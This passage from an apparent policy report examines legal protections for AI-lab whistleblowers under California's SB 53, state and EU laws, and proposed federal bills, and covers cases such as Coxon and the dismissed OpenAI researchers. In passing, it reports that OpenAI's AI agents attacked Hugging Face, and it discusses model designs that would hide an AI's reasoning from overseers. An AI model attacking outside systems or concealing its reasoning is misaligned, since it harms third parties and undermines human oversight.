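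Because xAI dismissed Kim before SB 53 took effect, he relies mainly on section 1102.5. His lawyers therefore have to connect each danger to a law. For weapons, they cite a federal law against teaching someone to make them while knowing that the person intends violence. For discrimination, they cite a California provision under which AI systems "should" not discriminate, which reads more like a principle than a prohibition.

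Kim's case also shows how SB 53 could protect some of a person's warnings but not others. He was leading research tools when he first raised the danger of biological weapons in January 2025, and he did not join the safety team full-time until that July. If the law had been in force, xAI could have argued that he was not a covered employee until then. The catastrophic-risk branch would not have covered his complaints about racial bias, whatever his job.

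### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsors first proposed special protections for employees and contractors, but New York will rely on its general whistleblower statute. That statute protects people who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It covers contractors and has no 50-casualty threshold. A product engineer in New York could therefore safely report a danger that breaks no law, when a counterpart in California could not.

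Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, SB 315. Separately, since 2025 the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who disclose, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to employees or to public health or safety. Employees do not have to work in a safety role to be protected.

In the EU, the whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Unlike SB 53, it can protect a disclosure to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public. The report must concern a breach of the law, but a serious unaddressed danger may be evidence of a breach, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. These rights operate through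 the national laws of EU countries, and an engineer employed in San Francisco probably could not use them against a Californian employer.

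## What would the proposed federal AI whistleblower bills add?

Whether a private-sector engineer has a right to warn about a lawful but dangerous model currently depends on the state where they work. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill on 15 May 2025 that would create this right nationwide. The bill, US Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, had two other Republicans and three Democrats as original co-sponsors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version, H.R. 3460, the same day, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

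### Whom the bill covers and what they could report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. It defines an employer as almost anyone in business who pays them for work, with no minimum size or computing power. It would therefore protect product engineers and independent contractors, whom SB 53 probably leaves out, if they warned about a catastrophic danger.

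Some outside testers might still be unprotected. If an auditing firm rather than the lab pays a tester, a court might decide that the lab is not the tester's employer, even if the lab demanded the tester's removal.

Covered people could report two kinds of problem:

- An **AI security vulnerability** is a lapse in security that could let somebody acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means.
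- An **AI violation** is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The security category is easier to satisfy because the employee does not have to show that a theft is likely or would hurt anyone. It closely fits Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security. The bill would have protected him for giving that memo to a manager, and probably for giving it to a board member. It would not have protected him for sharing the document that OpenAI cited when it dismissed him.

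Employees could report to the Attorney General, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who they reasonably believe can deal with the problem. Reports to Congress would be clearly covered, whereas SB 53 leaves this unclear. The list does not include the press. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI whistleblowers, proposes protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

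### Dangers that break no law

The danger part of the definition of "AI violation" does not require anyone to have broken the law. In version B of the engineer's case, where leaving out the failed biological weapons test was lawful, the engineer could report that managers knew of a specific danger and kept it from the people deciding on deployment. The bill also has no equivalent of SB 53's 50-casualty threshold.

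The engineer might have a claim even if the decision-makers read the result and deployed the model anyway. Unlike the urgent-concern procedure for intelligence employees, the bill does not exclude differences of opinion about policy. But the engineer would need reasonable grounds to think the lab's response was inappropriate, and those would be hard to show if the lab had added safeguards that seemed to work.

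The bill's wording is flawed because it protects information about a failure to respond to a danger, whereas Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose the danger itself. If the engineer reports the failed test to a supervisor within the hour and the lab dismisses the engineer that afternoon, the lab could argue that nobody had yet had time to respond, so there was no violation to report. A court might reject that argument, since dismissing the person who found the danger is not an appropriate response. Congress could avoid the question by protecting reports of the danger itself, as the 1989 Act does for government employees.

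Luskin (2025) identifies another gap in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. A company that ignores its own safety procedures does not commit an AI violation unless it also breaks federal law or mishandles a specific danger. Luskin would add ignoring those procedures to the definition, citing OpenAI's rushed testing of its GPT-4 Omni model in 2024. SB 53's duty to follow published safety frameworks does not fill this gap, because the only legal breaches the federal bill covers are breaches of federal law.

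The bill requires whistleblowers to have a reasonable belief, so an employee with an honest but groundless fear would have no protection. Luskin also writes that whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith, which is a looser standard than the bill's.

### From the Labor Department to a jury

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. The bill borrows the procedure that Congress created for airline workers in 2000, which would work as follows:

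1. The employee files a complaint within 90 days of the retaliation.
2. The department investigates whether the report contributed to the employer's action. The burden of proof then shifts to the employer, which must meet the same clear-and-convincing standard as under the 1989 Act.
3. If the department finds reasonable cause to believe the employee, it can order the employer to reinstate them while the case continues.
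4. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal jury.

Employees could easily misunderstand the bill's deadlines. The six-year limit, which Legal 500 contrasts with the three years available under the 1989 Act, applies only to the lawsuit. An employee would first have to file a complaint with the Labor Department, and the bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, so the airline procedure's 90 days would probably apply. Someone who spent four months looking for a lawyer could lose the claim.

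An employee who won their case would receive reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal fees. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and spent 18 months out of work would receive $900,000 in back pay before interest. The bill does not specify whether lost shares count as pay. If a court treated them as another kind of loss, the employee could recover their value, but not double that amount.

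No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first. The release that OpenAI used until 2024 could not have blocked a claim under this bill. The bill also covers the terms of "post-employment", so a former employee could argue that cancelling their vested equity because they made a report was retaliation.

However, the bill does not prohibit labs from asking people to sign such agreements. Someone who does not know that a clause is unenforceable might still stay silent because of it. AIWI therefore wants to add a ban on impeding reports, modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17.

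The bill offers no financial award for reporting. Luskin notes that whistleblowers' tips accounted for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. That shows how useful insiders can be, but many of those whistleblowers stood to receive a share of the money, so the figure is weaker evidence for a law that offers only protection.

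### Why the bill has not passed

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. Twenty-two groups later wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill, according to the Office of Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covers independent contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues praise the amendment for extending protection to contractors.

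In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any senator can block by objecting. Legal 500 reports the attempt but does not identify an objector or give a reason. The bill was still pending in November.

Other AI bills failed the same way at about that time. On 16 September, Republican Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill requiring developers to install an emergency "kill switch". He argued that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, a Republican objection stopped an AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). Paul's argument would not apply as easily to Grassley's bill, which does not regulate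 how companies build AI.

If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. That need not hurt the bill, since three Democrats were original co-sponsors. The defence bill was still under negotiation at the start of December, so Grassley's amendment still had a chance too.

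### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Obernolte has also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a much broader AI law, the Great American AI Act. Their 269-page discussion draft of June 2026 included whistleblower protections, according to Semafor. They then split it into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of these, the *FRONTIER Act* (US Congress, 2026), contains the safety rules for the most powerful models but does not prohibit retaliation. Committee jurisdiction may explain the omission, because this bill went to Energy and Commerce, while Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill was already before Education and Workforce.

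The FRONTIER Act would still help a whistleblower in one respect, because the Commerce Secretary could act on a warning by suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The largest labs would also have to give licensed outside assessors access to their records and staff. The engineer could tell an assessor about the missing result, and an assessor who concluded that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

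The bill would also let members of the public confidentially report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review reports from the public. This route is a poor fit for the engineer because a missing test result is not on the bill's list of incidents.

Anthropic has privately given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require the largest developers to protect whistleblowers, among other duties, and uses language from California's AI laws. If the whistleblower clause also follows SB 53, it could protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are safety specialists.

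| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against retaliation | Yes | No | Yes, but the terms are not public |
| New federal power to stop a model | None | Emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department may ask a federal judge to halt it |
| Effect on state law | No pre-emption clause | Displaces state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting | Displaces some state rules in the same areas |

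Grassley's bill and the FRONTIER Act would work better together than separately. If both passed, an engineer could report to a Commerce official with the power to stop the model, and sue if the lab retaliated. The FRONTIER Act would also require large labs to follow their safety frameworks. A lab that didn't would be violating federal law, which would count as an AI violation under Grassley's bill. That would close much of the gap that Luskin identified.

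### Would a federal law displace California's protections?

According to Saxena, the June draft would have pre-empted (overridden) state laws on how developers build AI models, with the pre-emption lasting three years. The FRONTIER Act's pre-emption is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this clause as aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

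None of the three subjects is employment, and the bill preserves general laws that do not target AI developers. Its likely effects on employees' rights therefore vary:

| State rule | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|
| General whistleblower statutes, such as California's section 1102.5 | They survive, because they apply to employers of all kinds |
| SB 53's ban on retaliation | It probably survives, because it concerns how labs treat staff and not what labs disclose |
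| SB 53's anonymous internal channel | Uncertain, because a lab must tell the employee how it is responding to a risk, which might count as a disclosure |
| SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports | The bill displaces them |

The pre-emption in the last row could still harm whistleblowers, since most lab staff in California rely on the state rules it would displace to make a dangerous omission reportable. Section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal law, so the FRONTIER Act's rules would eventually replace many of the lost ones. But pre-emption would apparently start as soon as the bill became law, while labs would have at least a year to adopt a federal framework. During that time, a lab could break its promise to show decision-makers every failed test without violating either law.

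The federal ban on false statements is also narrower than SB 53's, because it covers only knowingly inaccurate statements in the safety report a developer publishes with a new model.

Trahan was rewriting the bill in late 2026 to pre-empt only state laws less stringent than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan's version would be much safer for Californian employees.

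### The case against a federal law

Industry groups opposing SB 53 argued that illegality is a clearer standard than danger. The argument is stronger against Grassley's bill, which has no casualty threshold and defines AI broadly, excluding only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. A nurse who believed a hospital's AI system was sending patients home too early might qualify for protection. Managers would not always know in advance which complaints the law covered, and they might settle a weak claim to avoid having to meet the clear-and-convincing standard.

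The bill regulates only retaliation. A company could consider the nurse's warning, reject it and keep using the system, as long as it did not punish the nurse. The bill's breadth therefore seems acceptable. Its danger standard is familiar from the 1989 Act, but the phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is newer, and courts would need time to settle its meaning.

Companies may also worry about losing trade secrets. Grassley says in remarks on his office's website that the bill would not end non-disclosure agreements or companies' right to confidentiality. The bill protects only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. But it lets an employee send information to any of the 535 voting members of Congress without setting rules on how they must store it. A description of a lab's security weakness, or of how a model helps to make a weapon, could do serious harm if it leaked.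 A secure channel for technical details would reduce that risk without removing anyone's protection.

The bill may protect trade secrets too strongly. It covers only a "lawful act" of reporting, and federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials only when they report a suspected violation of law. If the engineer reported a danger that broke no law and included the lab's secret test method, the lab could argue that the report itself was unlawful.

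A final objection is that existing law already provides much of the protection in the bills. This is partly true for reports of illegal conduct, which Sarbanes-Oxley or section 1102.5 may protect. Luskin replies that Congress has repeatedly passed whistleblower laws for particular industries, including nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and finance in 2010. The stronger reply is that the bills would also protect reports of dangers that break no law, and existing law does not.

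### Classified information

Neither Grassley's bill nor the FRONTIER Act creates a way to report classified information. Grassley's bill covers dangers to national security but never mentions classification. An engineer at an AI contractor who gave a classified test result to an official without clearance would probably lose the bill's protection, because the disclosure would not be a lawful act. The engineer would also struggle to use the complaint procedure, since the Labor Department must notify everyone named in the complaint and the bill has no provision for secret evidence.

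Government employees would probably gain nothing from the bill. It defines an employer as a "person", and courts normally presume that this word excludes the federal government. Contractors' staff might gain more from S. 874, a separate bill in the Congressional Record about reprisals ordered by federal employees.

The FRONTIER Act's only mention of classified material lets the Commerce Secretary send Congress a classified annex about an emergency order. The act also lets a lab delay publishing its safety report on a confidential national security deployment, as long as the Under Secretary receives the report. An engineer on such a project might go years without a published report to compare with the original test data.

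## What happens to people who report, in practice?

In the six months to 31 March 2026, the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community closed six investigations into alleged reprisal and did not fully uphold any of the claims. The table draws on the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026).

| Person who complained | Alleged reprisal | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI employee who had warned that information collected by another agency contained secrets | Two adverse personnel actions | Unsubstantiated |
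| Two CIA employees, in separate cases, who said they had used the urgent-concern procedure | Unlawful personnel actions | Unsubstantiated in both cases |
| Contractor's employee working for ODNI | Loss of computer access, a recommendation to end the contract, and a blocked polygraph test | Unsubstantiated |
| ODNI employee | Unpaid work and two refused promotions | Partially substantiated |
| ODNI employee who cited nine protected disclosures | Disciplinary action and changed duties | Unsubstantiated |

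The partly successful claim led to one recommendation to ODNI's chief operating officer. The office also completed five investigations into other subjects and substantiated the allegations in two. One involved fraudulent professional certificates, and the other involved an employee who promoted a private business on a top-secret computer system. Reprisal is harder to prove than either kind of misconduct because the investigator has to establish why an official acted.

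Six cases are too few to show how often claims succeed in the long run. If the office upheld one claim in three on average, it would uphold at most one in a group of six about 35% of the time. An unsubstantiated claim may still be true. Christopher Fox, the Inspector General, reported "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies and from other inspectors general. His staff often have to request records from units that may be led by the people under investigation.

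The office does not publish how long each case took, but four of the six have case numbers beginning with 23. If that means the office opened them in 2023, those four each lasted at least 21 months. The contractor's employee who lost computer access would have waited at least that long to learn that the claim had failed.

Employees who lose inside their own agency can request an external review panel, but few requests seem to reach one. During the same six months, the office received five new requests, closed three and had 28 under evaluation. One panel was waiting for its members. At three closures every six months, clearing those 28 would take more than four and a half years, even with no new requests. In February 2026, Fox moved the programme to his legal staff, partly to speed it up.

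### Seven urgent concerns

Seven people submitted urgent-concern complaints in the same period, and none had gone to the Director or the intelligence committees by the end of it. Fox found that three complaints were not urgent concerns and that two came from people who were not entitled to use the procedure. One person withdrew, and one complaint was still open. The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard did reach Congress during those months, but the whistleblower had filed it the previous May.

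Fox's reasons for rejecting two of the three matter more than the totals. In one, an employee alleged that a former colleague had told a subordinate to collect intelligence on US persons, which would have broken an executive order. Fox noted that no collection had taken place, witnesses contradicted the complainant, and no records supported the story. The other alleged an arbitrary use of authority, and Fox wrote that the complainant had no first-hand knowledge of the officials' intent and was mostly speculating. The third was a dispute over an equal-opportunity complaint, which he reasonably classed as a personal employment grievance.

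Most of the reasons in the first two cases concern whether the allegation was true, which the statute treats separately from urgency. The office's flow chart shows the procedure ending as soon as the inspector general decides that a complaint is not urgent. The law gives people with weak evidence a direct route to Congress, but an inspector general can therefore block it by treating weak evidence as a lack of urgency.

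Fox has a partial answer in the surveillance case, since even the complainant agreed that no collection had occurred, and a "serious or flagrant problem" arguably must exist before anyone can report it. That answer is weaker in the other case, where the office received further evidence after the 14-day review had ended and said only that it might look into the matter under its general powers.

The engineer with the missing test result would be better placed than either complainant, because the original data exists and an investigator could find it. The complaint should identify the test, where the data is stored and who prepared the incomplete report. It should not guess why the result disappeared, since Fox rejected a complaint partly because it speculated about motive.

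The two ineligible complaints show how easily a person can choose the wrong procedure. One alleged contract fraud, but the complainant's employer did not count as part of the intelligence community, and the office passed the allegation to other investigators. In the other, a former intelligence employee alleged that an official had improperly refused to convene an external review panel. Former staff can use the procedure only for things they learned on the job, which may be why this complaint was ineligible.

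### Why lab staff have no comparable success rate

Even for the intelligence agencies, nobody can calculate an overall rate. Twelve inspectors general oversee the 18 agencies and offices, and Fox's office sees only part of their work. His office opened 318 complaints in the six months, 111 of them from ODNI staff and 101 from members of the public. NSA employees, who have their own inspector general, filed 17. In 2019 Congress ordered a system to notify Fox's office of whistleblower complaints made to the other inspectors general, but he reports that only a few of them take part and that they compile the information by hand.

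For private employees, the nearest equivalent is the Labor Department's record of retaliation claims under Sarbanes-Oxley and many other federal laws. The department can find that a claim has merit, approve a settlement or dismiss the claim, and employees can also withdraw their claims or take them to court. The success rate depends heavily on how one counts these outcomes. For example, if five of 100 claims end in a finding for the employee and 25 in a settlement, the rate is 5% counting only findings and 30% counting settlements too. Some settlements are generous and others barely cover a lawyer's bill, and the terms are often confidential.

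An intelligence inspector general investigates and makes recommendations rather than deciding a claim for money between two parties. A bank employee who reports fraud may also need quite different evidence from an NSA analyst who reports illegal surveillance, so a high success rate for one is a poor guide to the other's chances.

AI lab staff would be hard to find in the Labor Department's figures because most claims they can bring go to court or arbitration. Sarbanes-Oxley claims do start at the department, but that Act has covered Anthropic only since the company's listing and probably does not yet cover OpenAI. An engineer at either company who settled privately before filing anything would not appear in any public record.

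Neither set of figures includes people who decided not to report. A better law could lower the measured success rate if it encouraged more people with uncertain claims to come forward and led employers to settle strong claims early.

### Thirty known whistleblowers

Case studies can cover people whom official statistics miss. Beri and Baker took their 30 cases from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the steps the person took. They preferred to leave a field blank rather than guess.

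| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| Grudge as one of the motives | At least 33% |
| Hope of financial gain as one of the motives | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Career suffered | 43–57% |
| Career improved | 17–30% |

Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives as noble. Beri and Baker tried to correct for this by comparing several accounts of each case and considering what colleagues who stayed silent stood to gain or lose. Their conclusion is still a judgement based on published material, but it fits an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, who most often named integrity, justice and altruism as their motives even though the law offered them a share of the money recovered. Half of the 26 also reported health problems caused by stress,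 a harm that reinstatement and back pay do not repair.

The anonymity figure is probably much too low for whistleblowers in general, because those who are publicly identified are more likely to become famous. All four people who sought anonymity had it at first, but investigators later identified two of them, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to somebody outside it. This suggests that many people go outside only after an internal report has failed. The sampling method exaggerates this pattern, though, because people whose managers quietly fix the problem rarely appear on a list of notable whistleblowers.

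The same difficulty affects the retaliation rate of 57 to 67%. Retaliation attracts press coverage and lawsuits, so a list of famous cases may overstate how common it is. But employers who retaliated early and harshly may have silenced people before their cases became known. The sample cannot show which effect is larger, or whether intelligence staff fare worse than private employees, since only about six of the cases came from intelligence.

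Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, possibly a larger one than the SEC pays. The recommendation rests mainly on economic experiments and the SEC's experience, because only four of the 30 in their data used a procedure that could have paid them. SEC awards are also rare. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people. The engineer in version B would get nothing, because leaving out the failed test was lawful and nobody would be fined.

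### Two researchers who stated an opinion

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and announced on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, where he had worked before, was acting responsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers said so more openly in private than to the press, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*

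Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's safety methods, publicly agreed while still working there. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people. He stressed that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried instead about AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

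According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, Coxon first took his concerns to his bosses at Anthropic and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. He had been there for four months, and no shares vested until six, so by leaving he gave up equity he had not yet earned, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo had risked equity he already owned. There is no public sign that either company has taken legal action against Coxon, or that Anthropic has disciplined Hubinger.

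This outcome shows little about whistleblower law, because neither man appears to have disclosed a confidential fact. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors (Mint, *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). His complaint was about where the race would lead. He came closest to breaking a confidence when he mentioned private conversations, but he did not name the people who had confided in him.

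The two cases did test whether the labs would tolerate criticism. OpenAI's exit terms before May 2024 would have barred a former employee from writing Coxon's post, and Anthropic had promised not to use non-disparagement clauses against people who raised safety concerns. Hubinger took the greater legal risk because he still had a job to lose. SB 53 protects reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues, but a post on X is not such a report, so he would have had a weak claim under that law if Anthropic had dismissed him for it.

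### The effect on policy

Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, and members of Congress responded within days. According to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*, the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings by lab staff. Democrats led the response, but Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna called for a special session on AI. An Anthropic spokesperson said on 10 September that the company was interested in working with others on the pace of releases. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic was doing.

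Not all of the political action around Coxon's resignation can be credited to him. California enacted rules for AI auditors the day after he resigned, but the legislature had already passed them. House members had proposed compulsory security audits in July. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI about its AI agents, some of which had attacked Hugging Face that month. Coxon said he had been shocked by a report on the attack from METR, a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. His warning may have spread so far partly because METR had just published facts that made it plausible.

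The attention has so far led to more hearings than legislation. An attempt to pass Chuck Grassley's whistleblower bill by unanimous consent still failed in the Senate later in September. On 5 October Coxon testified to the New York City Council, which was considering a proposal to give whistleblowers part of any fine or penalty recovered from an AI company (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*). He told members that some kind of slowdown was necessary and that an emergency "kill switch" would not be enough.

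Coxon reached lawmakers within days, while the complaint about Gabbard took 257 days to reach them. But Coxon gave them an opinion, which they could not investigate the way they could investigate a missing test result.

### Three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI announced on 1 October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Three weeks earlier, Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

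The dispute concerns contact with an outside researcher. The three had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that would make an AI's reasoning harder to inspect. Current models write out much of their reasoning in text, which investigators had used to work out what OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. In August Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to agree not to build designs that hide this text. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the safety non-profit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

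On 1 September the news site The Information reported design details of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* story in Hindustan Times, reports that the staff found some of the three had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on the app Signal. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

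| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | Broken rules on sensitive information, not safety concerns or speaking out | A pretext for removing people who put safety first |
| Signal | Not an approved channel, but not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
| Confidential information | An investigation confirmed that they mishandled it | They never shared any outside the company |
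| Wang's access to an executive's email | No problem with the access itself | OpenAI gave repeated access as the reason for her dismissal; she had opened one email by mistake and reported it |

Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and OpenAI has not made one public. Without one, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI tolerated the researchers' blunt public opinions for several weeks, which somewhat supports its claim that it did not dismiss them for speaking out. But the timing also fits the researchers' account, since their complaint is mainly about how OpenAI treated their internal warnings and their work with outside safety groups.

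This is a much closer test of the law than Coxon's resignation, although none of the three appears to have sued. As safety staff, they may well be covered employees under SB 53, but the law does not list Greenblatt or METR as recipients, so it would not have protected anyone who gave them confidential details, whatever their reason. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to work with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). That argument might defeat an accusation of breaking company rules, but it would not make METR a recipient under the statute.

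Their best claim would rest on their internal warnings. Balesni's proposal went to at least one executive, who might qualify as a person with authority over him. He would still have to show that he reasonably believed OpenAI's own work posed a specific and substantial danger. A warning about a type of design that any lab might adopt could be too general. If he also showed that the warning contributed to his dismissal, the burden of proof would shift to OpenAI.

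The dismissals may already have discouraged others. In an open letter, the three wrote that OpenAI's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak later said colleagues had told him they were afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. These accounts are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company, but colleagues could reasonably be cautious when they do not know which rule the three broke. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer told the New York hearing she had not been involved in the decision and that the company had strong policies against retaliation.

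Clear rules on what staff may tell outside evaluators would prevent some of these disputes. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff access similar to an employee's and told its employees to share information with them, except in listed categories such as model design. An Anthropic engineer who wanted to show METR a missing test result could check that list first. The listed exceptions would still cover the subject that most worried the three OpenAI researchers.

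## Which protections would survive if a lab's work became a government project?

An engineer whose lab became part of a government project would lose some protections against retaliation and gain others. Which ones would depend on who employed the engineer and, even more, on whether the work was for an intelligence agency. The government could leave the lab privately owned and give it classified contracts. It could also own the lab and hire a company to run it, as the Energy Department does with its nuclear weapons laboratories, or move the work into a federal agency.

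| | Private lab with some classified contracts | Government-owned laboratory run by a contractor | Federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The lab | The contractor | The government |
| Retaliation law outside intelligence | Federal contractor statutes and state law | Federal contractor statutes, the Energy Department's own rule and perhaps state law | Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 |
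| Retaliation law for intelligence work | Intelligence statute, extended to contractors' staff in 2018 | The same | Intelligence statute |
| Jury trial for retaliation | Yes, outside intelligence | Yes, outside intelligence | No |
| Giving the press a classified result | Normally a crime | Normally a crime | Normally a crime |
| Giving the press an unclassified result | Not protected; the lab may sue | Not protected; the contractor may sue | Often protected outside intelligence |

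### A private lab with some classified contracts

If the lab where the engineer ran the failed biological weapons test also sells models to the Commerce Department, 41 U.S.C. § 4712 forbids the lab to dismiss, demote or otherwise punish staff for certain reports. 10 U.S.C. § 4701 sets nearly the same rule for contractors of the Defense Department and NASA.

Both sections protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and waste connected with a federal contract. The engineer in version B could therefore have a federal claim that most private employees lack, even though leaving out the failed result was lawful. It is unclear whether the danger must arise from the contract. The lab would probably argue that it must, since the other categories concern federal contracts or federal money. On a literal reading,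 though, the sections could already protect warnings about the commercial models of any lab that holds a federal contract.

The engineer could report to:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee;
- an inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress;
- a federal employee who oversees the contract;
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency;
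- a court or grand jury;
- a manager or colleague at the lab whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct.

The engineer's own supervisor might not fit the last category, so it would be safer to tell the compliance office as well.

An employee who suffers retaliation has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The agency head then has 30 days to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay, or refuse one. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company before a federal jury. The company has to meet the same clear-and-convincing standard as an agency under the 1989 Act, and no employment contract can waive these rights.

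However, a company may act against a whistleblower if a federal official orders it to, provided the order is mandatory and within the official's authority.

### The intelligence exclusion

Neither section protects an intelligence contractor's employee who reports information that relates to an intelligence agency's activity, or that the employee discovered while providing services to such an agency. An engineer who works on contracts for both Commerce and the NSA could still be protected when reporting what they learn on the Commerce contract. But if the engineer found a fault in the lab's public chatbot while adapting the model for the NSA, neither section would protect a report about it, even though the fault had nothing to do with intelligence.

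Congress partly filled this gap in January 2018 by extending the intelligence agencies' ban on reprisals to contractors' staff who make lawful disclosures to recipients such as the head of the contracting agency, according to the Congressional Research Service. In Federal News Network's *Intelligence community whistleblowers finally get a little help, from Congress* (2022), Melissa Wasser of the Project on Government Oversight said that a faulty definition still left some intelligence employees and contractors unprotected, and that a spending bill then before Congress would correct the definition.

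Contractors' staff, like intelligence employees, have difficulty enforcing these rights because they depend on the executive branch to do it. An engineer who worked on both a Commerce contract and NSA projects could therefore take a dispute over the Commerce work to a jury, but not a dispute over the NSA work.

### S. 874 and the House bill

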